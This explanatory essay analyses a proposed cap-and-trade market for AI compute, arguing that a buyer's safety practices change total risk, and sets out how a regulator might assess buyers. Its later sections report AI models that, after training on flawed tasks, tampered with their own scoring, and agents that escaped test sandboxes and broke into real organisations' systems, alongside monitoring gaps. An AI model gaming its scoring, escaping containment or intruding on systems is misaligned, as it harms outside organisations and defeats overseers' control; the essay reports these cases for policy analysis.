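# Why a compute buyer's identity matters when an emitter's identity does not

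## Why the emitter's identity drops out of carbon trading

A tradable cap on AI compute is a proposed way of regulating artificial intelligence. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, measured in operations (FLOP, short for floating-point operations) or chip capacity. A regulator would fix the total compute available in a period, divide it into allowances, and let states or firms trade them. Nobody has yet built such a market. Its supporters take the design from cap-and-trade, the system governments use to limit carbon dioxide (CO2) from power plants and factories. A carbon regulator can let anyone buy from anyone because a ton of CO2 does the same harm to the climate whoever emits it. It is much less clear whether a regulator could let anyone buy compute, and the answer depends on exactly why the buyer's identity does not matter in carbon trading.

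### How cap-and-trade works

The regulator first caps total emissions for a period. It issues allowances up to that cap, each good for one ton, and either auctions them or gives them away, often in proportion to past emissions. Holders may use their allowances, sell them or, in many schemes, save them for a later year. At the end of the period, the regulator compares each plant's emissions with the allowances its owner surrenders. Tietenberg, in *The Evolution of Emissions Trading*, rated the American sulfur dioxide programme for power plants the most successful version of the idea so far. Under that programme, a utility without enough allowances pays a penalty on every excess ton and forfeits the same number of tons from the following year's allowances. The buyer's identity matters so little that even private citizens may buy sulfur allowances and "retire" them, so that no one can use them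 to pollute.

Economists since Arthur Pigou in 1920 had wanted a tax on each unit of pollution, equal to the damage it does, while lawmakers preferred legal limits. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that explicit, transferable rights would end up with whoever valued them most, and within a decade Tom Crocker had applied this idea to air pollution and John Dales to water. Trading pollution rights under a legal limit satisfied both groups because it also put a price on pollution. The European Union opened the largest carbon market of this kind in 2005, with some 12,000 installations at the start.

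An invented example with two plants shows why trade helps. Suppose each plant emits 100 tons of CO2 a year, their combined cap is 120 tons, and the regulator gives each 60 allowances. Plant A can cut its emissions for €20 a ton, while Plant B, which is older, pays €60. If they can't trade, each has to cut 40 tons. If they can, A cuts 80 tons and sells 40 allowances to B, which then cuts nothing.

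| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Plant A's cuts | 40 tons, €800 | 80 tons, €1,600 |
| Plant B's cuts | 40 tons, €2,400 | none |
| Total cost of cutting | €3,200 | €1,600 |
| Total emissions | 120 tons | 120 tons |

At a price of €40 an allowance, B pays A €1,600 and is €800 better off than if it had made the cuts itself. A spends €800 of that on extra cuts and is also €800 better off. Tietenberg (2003) makes the same point generally: the seller earns more from selling an allowance than from using it, and the buyer gets more value from the allowance than it paid. In real plants, each further ton costs more to cut than the last, so trade continues only until cutting the next ton would cost both the same.

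If one ton of CO2 causes climate damage h, the total damage is 60h + 60h = 120h without trade and 20h + 100h = 120h with trade. The total is the same because a ton does the same damage whether plant A or plant B emits it. The IPCC, the United Nations' panel of climate scientists, explains that gases that last for years have time to spread around the globe, whereas most short-lived pollutants remain in the air for days or weeks and act more regionally. The IPCC's *Global Carbon and other Biogeochemical Cycles and Feedbacks* lists CO2 among the well-mixed gases.

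Trading does not change the damage under a given cap, but it may change the cap that a legislature is willing to set. Bills against acid rain failed repeatedly in the United States until one included sulfur trading. According to Tietenberg, trading lowered the expected cost enough for that bill to pass.

### The theorems and their conditions

Montgomery (1972), in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*, started from a result by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow had shown that markets could in principle take care of any harm to outsiders if there were a separate good for each type of harm, each party causing it and each party suffering it. But each of these markets would have only one buyer and one seller, and nothing would push them towards a competitive price. In general, a market has fewer traders the more narrowly its goods are defined by who is dealing with whom.

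Montgomery's way out was to stop defining the good by the parties. Krupnick, Oates and Van de Verg (1983), in *On Marketable Air-Pollution Permits*, restate his problem for a region with m sources of pollution and a number of "receptor" points where the regulator cares about air quality. One unit of emissions from source i adds an amount dᵢⱼ to the pollution at receptor j. The task is to choose emissions e₁ to eₘ so as to

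minimise c₁(e₁) + … + cₘ(eₘ), subject to d₁ⱼe₁ + … + dₘⱼeₘ ≤ qⱼ at every receptor j,

where cᵢ is a source's cost of holding its emissions to a given level and qⱼ is the pollution standard at the receptor. Montgomery's "pollution licenses" are rights to add to the pollution at a particular receptor, so that a source emitting eᵢ must hold dᵢⱼeᵢ of them for each receptor it affects. He proved that competitive trading in these licences reaches the least-cost solution, and does so from any initial allocation. The regulator need know nothing about anyone's costs.

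The drawback is that each firm must trade in as many markets as there are receptors downwind of it. Montgomery therefore also considered "emission licenses", rights to emit that firms could trade only if pollution did not increase at any receptor. These are simpler to trade, but he found that they lead to the least-cost solution only from certain starting allocations, and sometimes from none. Krupnick and his co-authors attributed this problem to the trading condition. If the regulator instead allows any trade that keeps every receptor within its standard, even one that worsens the air at a clean receptor, trading can reach the least-cost solution from any starting allocation.

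Almost none of this apparatus is needed for CO2. There is in effect one receptor, the atmosphere, and every d is the same, so the only constraint is that total emissions must not exceed the cap. Tietenberg calls this the "uniformly mixed" case. In this case a single price for everybody meets the target at least cost, as William Baumol and Wallace Oates proved in 1971. Where the d's differ, sources that do more damage per unit have to pay more per unit.

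Even then, the owner's identity does not matter. Krupnick and colleagues note that the d's depend on the chimney's location and height, the temperature of the gas and the weather. If a new owner buys the plant and runs it in the same way, its d's do not change.

A regulator can also make the differences between sources irrelevant by defining the target as total emissions. Baumol and Oates's result holds for any such target, whatever effects the emissions have. The sulfur programme aimed to cut emissions by 10 million tons from the 1980 level, and utilities could trade allowances across the country, although sulfur dioxide does much of its damage downwind of the plant. The market then meets the target at least cost, but total emissions are an imperfect measure of the harm. Total compute would be an imperfect measure too if a regulator capped it.

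For politicians, the most important part of Montgomery's result is that the starting allocation doesn't affect the outcome. Hahn and Stavins (2012), in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, call this the independence property. The final pattern of emissions is the cheapest one available, regardless of who first received the allowances. The two plants again show why. If A receives all 120 allowances, it will still cut 80 tons and sell 100 allowances to B, since each is worth up to €60 to B and only €20 to A. If B receives all 120, it will keep 100 and sell 20 to A. Either way, A emits 20 tons and B emits 100, though the allocation determines which plant gains financially. Hahn and Stavins point out that a government can therefore set the cap on environmental grounds and let the legislature distribute the allowances in whatever way wins the votes.

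The property holds only under certain conditions, which real markets do not always meet. There must be enough traders that none can move the price, and they must want to keep their costs down and be able to find each other cheaply. Tietenberg attributes high transaction costs in the early years of sulfur trading to the confidentiality of private sale prices. A firm's allocation must also not depend on what it does next. If a firm receives more free allowances when it produces more, it has a reason to produce more, so the allocation affects emissions. Giving out allowances in proportion to output is the most common method of free allocation in existing schemes, according to *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026).

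### Where identity does matter in carbon markets

Carbon regulators sometimes care who is trading, for several reasons that have something in common.

A ton of CO2 has the same effect on the climate whichever plant emits it, but a coal plant also emits soot and sulfur, which its neighbours breathe. In the example, trading raised plant B's emissions from 60 tons to 100. If B stands next to a town, the town has a fair complaint about the sale. Tietenberg reports that trading does have side effects through pollutants outside the cap, most of them beneficial and some harmful. The remedy is a separate limit on soot, or a restriction on trades into that district.

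The independence property can also fail because of market power, which Hahn and Stavins call an obvious cause in *Why cap and trade should and does have appeal to politicians*. A dominant seller can hold back allowances to keep the price high, and its customers then make expensive cuts that someone else could have made cheaply. The cost of meeting the cap then depends on who holds the allowances. Emissions still cannot exceed the cap, and they will be below it if the seller leaves some of the allowances it held back unused.

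Between about 2009 and 2011, criminals exploited the EU's carbon market in two ways. Some bought allowances from another country free of value-added tax, charged the tax when they resold them at home, and vanished before paying it to the treasury. Others broke into accounts at the registries, the electronic ledgers that record who holds which allowances, and transferred the allowances out. The authorities responded with stricter identity checks on people opening registry accounts. These checks protect tax revenue and property. A stolen allowance still covers one ton, so registry staff have no reason to ask how carefully an applicant runs its plant.

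The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty, gave industrial countries binding emission targets and let them trade parts of their national totals, or "assigned amounts". Under the trading rules adopted in 2005 and published by the UNFCCC, the United Nations climate convention, a state could trade only if it was a party to the Protocol and its assigned amount had been calculated and recorded. It also needed a national system for estimating its emissions and a registry for its holdings. It had to file a yearly emissions inventory and keep its assigned amount accounts up to date. A compliance body could suspend a state that failed to meet these requirements, and firms trading under that state's authority then had to stop until the suspension ended. The secretariat kept a public list of eligible states.

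These tests all concern bookkeeping. Formally they applied to buying as well as selling, since an ineligible state could neither "transfer" nor "acquire", but the danger lay with the seller. Suppose plant A sells its 40 allowances and then makes no cuts. A emits 100 tons, B legitimately emits another 100, and the total is 200 under a cap of 120. A state could do the same deliberately, or by accident if it kept poor records.

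Kyoto therefore also had a rule that applied only to sellers. Each state had to hold a reserve equal to 90 per cent of its assigned amount or five times its most recently reviewed yearly emissions, whichever was lower. A state with an assigned amount of 500 million tons over the five-year period and current emissions of 80 million a year would have had to hold 400 million and could have sold 100 million. The reserve was meant to address the concern that states might "oversell" and then miss their own targets, according to UNFCCC's *International Emissions Trading*.

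A buyer with bad records is a problem too, because of its uncounted emissions, but these would warm the planet whether or not it had bought any allowances. Every allowance it buys is one that nobody else can use. Fraud and bad accounts can change how many tons reach the atmosphere, market power changes what the cuts cost, and soot is a different pollutant, but the climate damage from a ton still doesn't depend on who emitted it. Kyoto's designers could therefore concentrate on bad sellers. A compute regulator would have to worry about the buyer even if the seller were scrupulous, the accounts perfect and the cap intact, because the effect of a unit of compute on other people can depend on who uses it.

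### What a compute allowance would be

An allowance in such a market would entitle its holder to use a set amount of compute in a set period, such as 10²⁵ FLOP in one calendar year. The holder could use the allowance or sell it to another state or firm. Using it would still require owning or renting chips. At the end of the year, the regulator would compare the compute each holder had used with the allowances it had surrendered, as carbon regulators do with tons of emissions.

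Published proposals differ on what to count. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, would cap only the compute for training runs that a regulator classes as high-stakes, with a multiplier that makes riskier developers surrender more allowances. He argues that an outsider can verify compute, much as one measures carbon at the smokestack, because cloud companies already meter and bill it by the chip-hour. Bornstein and Bedi would exempt training and cap the electricity that firms use each year to run finished models for customers. They count electricity because they want to lower emissions and give small companies a better chance. A firm whose chips use half as much electricity per operation would get twice the compute from the same allowance. They would also hand out allowances in proportion to the operations each firm already performs. Unless the regulator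 scaled these allowances to a fixed total, their supply would grow with the industry, and the scheme would hardly cap electricity use.

Their model of how a firm behaves is useful all the same. A firm weighs the better performance that comes with more operations against the running cost a of each operation and the market price b of the right to perform it. Its best choice is

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k + 1)),

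where k describes how fast a model's errors fall as compute rises. The firm's initial allocation appears nowhere in the formula. It settles only whether the firm buys or sells, which is the independence property over again, with operations in place of tons. Nor is there any term for harm to other people, a reasonable omission in a scheme for saving electricity and a serious one in a scheme for limiting danger. Christoph, whose scheme is of the second sort, concedes that "Compute is not harm" and would have evaluations and incident reporting alongside the market. Both schemes are proposals only, and no regulator has yet issued a compute allowance.

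## What a trade between two compute holders does to total risk

If a unit of compute does more harm in some hands than in others, a cap on compute does not cap the harm. The reasoning takes only a few lines. Suppose holder i uses xᵢ units of compute and each unit carries a risk rᵢ to other people. This risk per unit is an expected harm in money, so a one-in-a-million chance of a billion-dollar accident counts as $1,000. Total risk is

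R = r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ + … + rₙxₙ.

Now a seller S transfers q units to a buyer B. The seller's part of the total falls by q times r_S, the buyer's rises by q times r_B, and everyone else's stays the same, so

change in R = q(r_B − r_S).

A trade leaves total risk unchanged only if the buyer and seller are equally risky. In a carbon market, a ton does the same climate damage whoever emits it, so a trade never changes the total. When compute holders differ in risk, a sale has what economists call an identity-dependent externality, a harm to others whose size depends on who the buyer is.

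The d's in Krupnick and his co-authors' account of air pollution also differ from source to source, but they depend on the chimney rather than on who owns it. With compute, the risk depends on the buyer's own software, security and purposes, so it can change as soon as the allowance changes hands.

### An invented example with three holders

Suppose the cap is 100 units and three firms hold all the allowances. A is careful, B is less careful and C is careless, with risks per unit of 1, 2 and 5 respectively. C then buys 20 units from A.

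| | Risk per unit | Units before | Risk before | Units after | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 2 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| C | 5 | 30 | 150 | 50 | 250 |
| Total | | 100 | 250 | 100 | 330 |

Total risk rises by 20 × (5 − 1) = 80, although nobody has cheated and the cap has held.

A and C both gain from this trade. Suppose every holder can earn 13 from a unit of compute before paying for safeguards. A spends 4 a unit on testing and guarding its models, while C spends 1. A unit is worth 9 to A and 12 to C, so any price in between suits them both. Trading 20 units gains them 60 in total, but other people bear 80 of extra risk, so the trade causes a net loss of 20.

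C can offer more only because it does without safeguards. A spends 3 more per unit than C on safeguards, which reduces the risk to strangers by 4. The safeguards are therefore worth having, but A pays for them and strangers get the benefit. Whenever a careful firm sells compute to a careless one that earns equally well from it, the two firms together gain the savings on safeguards, and others bear the added risk. The sale does net harm if the careful firm's extra safeguards are worth more than they cost.

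C will keep buying past 20 units as long as it values another unit more than its rivals do. In practice, each further unit would probably be worth less to C than the last, so it would stop at some point. Under the same cap of 100 units, total risk could range from 100, if A held them all, to 500, if C held them all.

The regulator can't prevent this by initially giving the allowances to careful firms. The independence property is now a disadvantage, because if A receives all 100 allowances, C will buy them from A.

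### A measured case from sulfur trading

Something like this happened when American power plants traded sulfur allowances, although there the risk depended on where the plant was. In *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017) estimated the health damage from the programme in 2002 and compared it with the damage if every generating unit had emitted only what its own allocation allowed, plus whatever it drew from allowances saved in earlier years. Their model followed emissions from each plant to the fine particles in the air, the people who breathe them and the resulting deaths, each valued at $6 million.

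Damage was $2.1 billion higher with trading, or 1.8 per cent of the total. Sellers were more likely to be in thinly populated areas west of the Mississippi, and buyers were in the Midwest and East, where more people lived downwind. In the formula, r_B was therefore larger than r_S.

Chan and colleagues also estimate that trading saved about $200 million in compliance costs compared with a uniform emission standard. They warn against subtracting this from the $2.1 billion to conclude that trading was a mistake, because the $200 million covers only 761 coal-fired units, is a lower bound, and comes from a different comparison. Health damage from those units was slightly lower with trading than under the uniform standard. The $2.1 billion still shows that a market can keep to its cap while moving emissions to places where they do more harm. A sulfur regulator could have foreseen this from a map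 of where people live, but no such map exists for the buyers of compute.

### Why the careless firm outbids, and how liability could stop it

C outbids A because it pays nothing for the harm it risks. One obvious remedy is to make each firm liable for all the harm it causes. If both can afford to pay, A expects to pay 1 a unit in damages, which lowers the value of a unit to it from 9 to 8. C expects to pay 5, which lowers its value from 12 to 7, so A now outbids C. But if the firms differ only in their safeguards, C can do better by copying A's, which costs 3 more a unit and saves 4 in damages. C's units are then also worth 8 to it, and they are no more dangerous than A's. In either case, the regulator can let the firms trade.

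However, C may not be able to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses parties whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 has no more reason to fear a $100,000 judgment than a $30,000 one, since he loses everything either way. Similarly, a power company with $100 million in assets may build a reactor that could do billions of dollars in damage.

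In Shavell's model, the efficient level of care is the one that minimises

c + p(c)L,

where c is the cost of care, p(c) the chance of an accident when a party takes that much care, and L the loss if it happens. In the example, A's safeguards bring this sum to 4 + 1 = 5 a unit and C's to 1 + 5 = 6, so A's level of care is the efficient one. A party with assets y smaller than L will, if it is indifferent to risk, minimise c + p(c)y instead. The less it owns, the less care it takes, and with few enough assets it takes none.

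Suppose C could pay for only half of the harm from an accident. If it stays careless, it expects to pay 2.5 per unit in damages, so a unit is worth 13 − 1 − 2.5 = 9.5 to it. If it adopted A's safeguards, a unit would be worth 13 − 4 − 0.5 = 8.5. C therefore stays careless and still outbids A, to whom a unit is worth 8.

These figures assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than due care. Shavell proved that a negligence rule induces proper care from some parties that are too poor for strict liability to do so, because taking due care frees them from liability altogether. In the example, strict liability makes C careful only if it could pay more than 75 per cent of the harm. If courts treat A's safeguards as due care, a negligence rule lowers that threshold to 60 per cent.

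Under a negligence rule, careful parties do too much of a risky activity because they don't pay for accidents that happen despite their care. This matters less under a cap, which already limits the amount of compute. But courts would have to decide what due care means for an AI developer, and a firm with very few assets would still ignore their standard.

Ganuza and Gomez (2014) studied auctions for a project that might injure outsiders, where the winner could take precautions but couldn't be made to pay more in damages than its assets were worth. Less solvent firms bid more aggressively, so competition tends to select a firm that can't pay for an accident. Compute allowances would also tend to go to buyers that can't pay for the harm they cause, if buyers could use them at other people's risk.

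One way to address this is to require firms to buy insurance. Few of the firms that most need cover would buy it voluntarily. If the man with $30,000 buys insurance for $100,000, seven-tenths of his premium pays for losses he would never have had to bear. Texas therefore used a 2001 law to make oil and gas drillers buy private cover for damage beyond their own assets. According to the American Economic Association, insurers based premiums on a driller's ability to pay for environmental damage and its safety record.

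Boomhower (2019) found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* that small firms produced less as a result and that their environmental record improved substantially. Most of the production they gave up went to larger firms with better records. In terms of the example, the asset moved from C to A, and no official had to approve the buyer.

This is the best evidence that liability can change who ends up holding a dangerous asset, but it may not carry over to AI. Insurers in Texas could look up a driller's safety record. Shavell warns that insurance can reduce care where insurers can't observe it, and he thinks they will find it easier to check that a firm has installed a safety device than to judge how well it trains its operators. Also, if an AI accident could do more damage than any developer or insurer could pay for, the careful firms would be judgment-proof too.

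### When the careful firm can pay more

The careless firm's advantage also disappears if the careful one earns enough from its compute. If A earned 18 a unit instead of 13, a unit would be worth 14 to it after safeguards, and it would buy from C at any price between 12 and 14. On 20 units, the two firms would gain 40 and other people would be spared 80 of risk. A needs to earn only a little over 16 a unit to buy from C. It might do that with better researchers, or with customers who pay extra for a model they can trust.

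Differences in earning power can be large. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, from SpaceX, whose Grok models compete with Anthropic's Claude models. The site had over 220,000 AI chips and 300 megawatts of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used*. SpaceX had run into connection delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link the site to its other data centres, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). It let the site for $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic was short of compute. Its annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*.

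Compute went to the firm that could earn more from it. The reported reasons (bad connections on one side, too many customers on the other) have little to do with what either firm spends on safety, so the price doesn't show whether the deal raised or lowered total risk. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had called Anthropic "evil" earlier in the year. He then said he had spent time with its senior staff to learn what they do to make Claude good for humanity, and was impressed. But this was a seller's private opinion of a buyer who was paying him well, which is a poor substitute for a regulator's assessment.

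### How a trade can change the risk per unit itself

So far each firm's risk per unit has stayed the same, however much compute it or its rivals hold. Firms in a race may not behave like that. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who buy compute and divide it between performance, which improves their chance of winning, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. The winner takes a fixed prize. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and everybody bears a loss. A developer that puts u units of compute into performance and v units into safety gets

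performance = b·u^β,

odds of avoiding a disaster = a·v^α / performance^θ.

Here a and b describe how productive its safety and performance work is, and α and β how fast each responds to more compute. The exponent θ describes the "safety tax", AI researcher Paul Christiano's term for the extra cost of deploying a system aligned with human values instead of an equivalent one that isn't. If θ is high, each gain in performance makes the system much harder to keep safe. If θ is zero or negative, there is little or no tax. Jensen and colleagues suggest this may be true of self-driving cars, which customers are unlikely to buy unless they are capable and safe.

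For identical developers, they find that raising the price of compute, as a cap would, makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ > α/β. If a developer multiplies its spending on both purposes by c, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). With α and β both at one half and θ at 2, four times the compute halves those odds, so cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely. With θ at zero, four times the compute doubles them. If the model is right, a cap makes racing developers safer only where the safety tax is steep.

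The results for unequal developers bear on trade more directly. Jensen and colleagues consider the case where one developer gets its compute more cheaply than the other, at half the price in most of their examples. The discount sometimes, but not always, does the most good when it goes to the more careful developer. Suppose only the winner's system can cause a disaster, and one developer thinks safety is harder to achieve than its rival does. It is better to help the developer that thinks safety is harder if their beliefs differ enough, but it may be better to help the other if they differ only somewhat.

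Their appendix defines care differently, as the size of the loss a developer expects to suffer in a disaster. Under this definition, the discount does more good going to the *less* careful developer in many cases. A careless developer cuts more corners than a careful one when it falls behind, and it can spend more on safety once it has an advantage. Helping the careful developer can therefore increase the danger from its rival by more than its own extra care offsets.

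The formula can allow for this. If r′ᵢ and x′ᵢ are a holder's risk per unit and its compute after the trade, then

change in R = q(r_B − r_S) + Σ x′ᵢ(r′ᵢ − rᵢ).

The second term covers changes in everyone's behaviour. In the example, C holds 50 units after buying from A. If the purchase relieved the pressure on C enough to cut its risk per unit from 5 to 3.4, total risk would return to 250, and if C improved further, the trade would make everyone safer. C would have to become about a third less dangerous merely because it had bought more compute, which is a lot to hope for. The second term can also raise total risk, if A responds to C's purchase by cutting its own safeguards.

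I would not put much weight on the exact cases in which one developer or the other deserves the discount. Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model algebraically, so they tested their claims at a finite number of parameter values, and they say that these are not strict mathematical results. A discount also differs from a trade, since it gives one developer more compute without taking any from the other. But the model undermines the simple rule that compute should always go to the more careful bidder. In one case, who gets the compute matters even more than the formula suggests. A developer with a large enough discount gets so far ahead of its rivals that it can stop racing and spend freely on safety, and the chance of a disaster approaches zero. This result depends on the prize being fixed, so that the leader gains nothing from still better performance.

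### Who would deny that holders differ

Some people think it makes no difference who builds the most dangerous AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put this view in the title of their 2025 book on superintelligence (AI that is smarter than humans at every mental task), *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues give the reasons in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Developers train their models instead of writing them line by line, so they can't set a model's goals directly or reliably explain its choices. Once a model is capable enough to take over, there may be no second chance to correct a mistake. Developers with good intentions face these problems too.

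If this is right, every r is equal and enormous. Trade would leave total risk unchanged, as it does with carbon, but there would be no case for issuing allowances at all. Scher and colleagues therefore propose a halt. Under their draft agreement, led by the United States and China, nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Bornstein and Bedi put the largest training runs at close to 10²⁷ FLOP, about a thousand times the proposed limit.

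Even Scher and colleagues don't treat all builders as quite equal. They call it an irresponsible gamble to have early AI systems do the research needed to make later ones safe, but they allow that the plan might work if a "sufficiently cautious actor" carried it out. Their list of dangers also includes terrorists using AI to make biological weapons and governments using it to oppress their people, both of which depend heavily on who has the compute.

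But however much holders differ, a market makes sense only for compute that is worth more to its holder than the harm it risks. If a careful developer had a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction and a careless one 50 per cent, a regulator should refuse to sell to either. In the invented example, even C passes this test, since a unit is worth 12 to it and risks 5. The case for a ban therefore depends on the level of r, while the case for screening buyers depends on how much r differs between them. Someone could accept a ban on the largest training runs and still want to know who was buying the remaining compute.

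The buyer's identity also doesn't matter if the cap is meant to save energy, as it is for Bornstein and Bedi. They estimate that OpenAI uses about 850,000 kilowatt-hours a day to answer 2.5 billion prompts, which causes about 350 tons of CO2 at the average carbon intensity of American electricity. A kilowatt-hour from a coal plant does more harm than one from a dam, but the harm doesn't depend on how careful the buyer is. Their proposal therefore lets efficient firms sell surplus allowances to inefficient ones with no test of the buyer.

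Bornstein and Bedi give the regulator one way to treat firms differently, a multiplier called the "assistance factor" that changes how many free allowances each firm gets. The regulator could lower it for a firm that had broken the rules or acted as a monopolist. But the independence property holds in their model too, so the firm would buy the allowances it no longer received for free and operate at the same level, with less money. Bornstein and Bedi also worry about who controls the most advanced AI and ask what will happen if the aims of a few companies diverge from the public's, but a cap on electricity would not address that concern.

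Another objection is that risk depends on how compute is used, and the holder is only a proxy for that. Suppose compute is harmless except when used for one dangerous kind of work, where it carries a risk of 10 per unit. If A devotes 10 per cent of its compute to this work, B 20 per cent and C 50 per cent, their average risks per unit are 1, 2 and 5, as in the example. Yet a unit that C uses to design drugs is no more dangerous than one that A uses for the same purpose. A regulator who could see what every chip was doing would limit the dangerous work and let anyone buy compute. Scher and colleagues partly take this approach when they propose to monitor whether chips are training new models or running existing ones, and to leave room for safe applications such as self-driving cars. Risk per unit may also vary with the size of a training run, so that using 10²⁶ FLOP to train one model could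 be more dangerous than spreading the same amount over a hundred.

I think this objection is partly right. Holders pose different risks partly because they use compute differently, and regulating the use is better where a regulator can observe it. But a regulator must decide on a sale before the buyer has used the compute, and the buyer's identity may then be the best clue to what it will do. Use also doesn't explain all of the difference in risk. Two firms could train the same model on the same number of chips, and one might miss a dangerous flaw that the other's tests would have caught, or leave the finished weights where a thief could copy them. A state may also have more to fear from that model if the firm that trains it answers to a rival government.

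## Checking a buyer's safety practices

A regulator ruling on a sale needs an estimate of the buyer's risk per unit of compute before the buyer has used any. Nobody can measure that risk directly, so an assessor can only look at how the buyer trains, tests and guards its models, and judge how much harm those practices would allow.

One experiment suggests that a buyer's safety practices matter. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a scorer rewards success. If a task is flawed, the model can earn the reward by cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulated tests, the model then attacked computers outside its assignment and tampered with its own scoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public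 models misbehaved as much. Two firms with the same chips could therefore produce models that differ in how dangerous they are, depending on how well each firm removes flawed tasks. Removing them is hard even for a firm that tries. When Anthropic froze its training tasks for a month in April 2026, it found problems in over 10 per cent of them. However, Anthropic ran the experiment on its own models, and a second AI model simulated the outside world, so the effect in real use could be larger or smaller.

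### What an assessor would examine

Two failures in the summer of 2026 show how a buyer's evidence can mislead. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks on their own. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out of an isolated test environment and, without any human telling them to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during similar tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with a contractor had left the test machines connected to the internet when they should have been offline.

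An assessor would probably start with the buyer's tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon. Before a training run begins, the new model doesn't exist, so the buyer can show only its last model's results and a plan for when to pause training and test the new one. Tests at the end of the run may come too late, because staff often use a model before the public does. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers on safety, notes that OpenAI completed its outside testing only after "some period of broad internal use". A reassuring result may also mean that the testers didn't test the model thoroughly, or looked for the wrong thing. Anthropic admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as its models later showed.

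The assessor would also want to know what the buyer's agents can reach. A buyer can describe its sandbox, an isolated computer on which agents work, but the description shows only what the agents are supposed to be able to reach. Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, which was wrong. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but its agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. Records of attempts to break out are better evidence than a description. Anthropic now asks outside testers to have the model itself try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, before they run any hacking test.

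With monitoring, the usual gap is in coverage. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning during many of its largest training runs, but it did not run them on the tests that led to the break-in. It estimates that its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live but generally checked only a sample of the records afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Anthropic's search covered 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to a break-in. If k runs out of N are bad, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one of them is roughly

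1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ.

On Anthropic's figures, a sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 4 per cent chance of including at least one of the six bad runs, and a sample of 10,000 a 36 per cent chance. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding one, a reviewer would have had to read about 55,000 runs and recognise a bad one on sight. An assessor should therefore ask what share of runs the buyer monitors in real time, and what its staff do with the alerts. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms.

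Safeguards against misuse include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and adding filters (classifiers) that block those requests or the answers to them. A buyer can show that these safeguards work on its public product, but they may not cover everyone who uses the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports on one such gap, which lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. The assessor needs a list of every group that can use the model without the filters, including the buyer's own staff and outside testers.

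Somebody must also have the power to halt a run. An organisation chart is weak evidence of this, because a superior may be able to overrule the named safety officer. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind can stop a release without the executives' consent. People with the power may also decline to use it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and on-call staff decided that the test could continue. Another team had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp its significance. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity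 unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A log of runs that a buyer has stopped, with the reasons and the delay, would be better evidence than the chart.

The last item is incident reporting. A buyer may have a clean record only because nobody looked for incidents. Anthropic's earliest break-in dated from April, but the company didn't begin its search until 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. The two affected organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of the month had not noticed anything. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught these incidents.

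### How far ratings and tests separate developers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes its index twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on nine developers, using 37 indicators in six domains. Most of the evidence was public, and five developers also answered a survey. Seven outside experts graded the developers against fixed standards, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (zero). Each expert graded the domains they knew best and set their own weights. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain and then averaged the domain grades.

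| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
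| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

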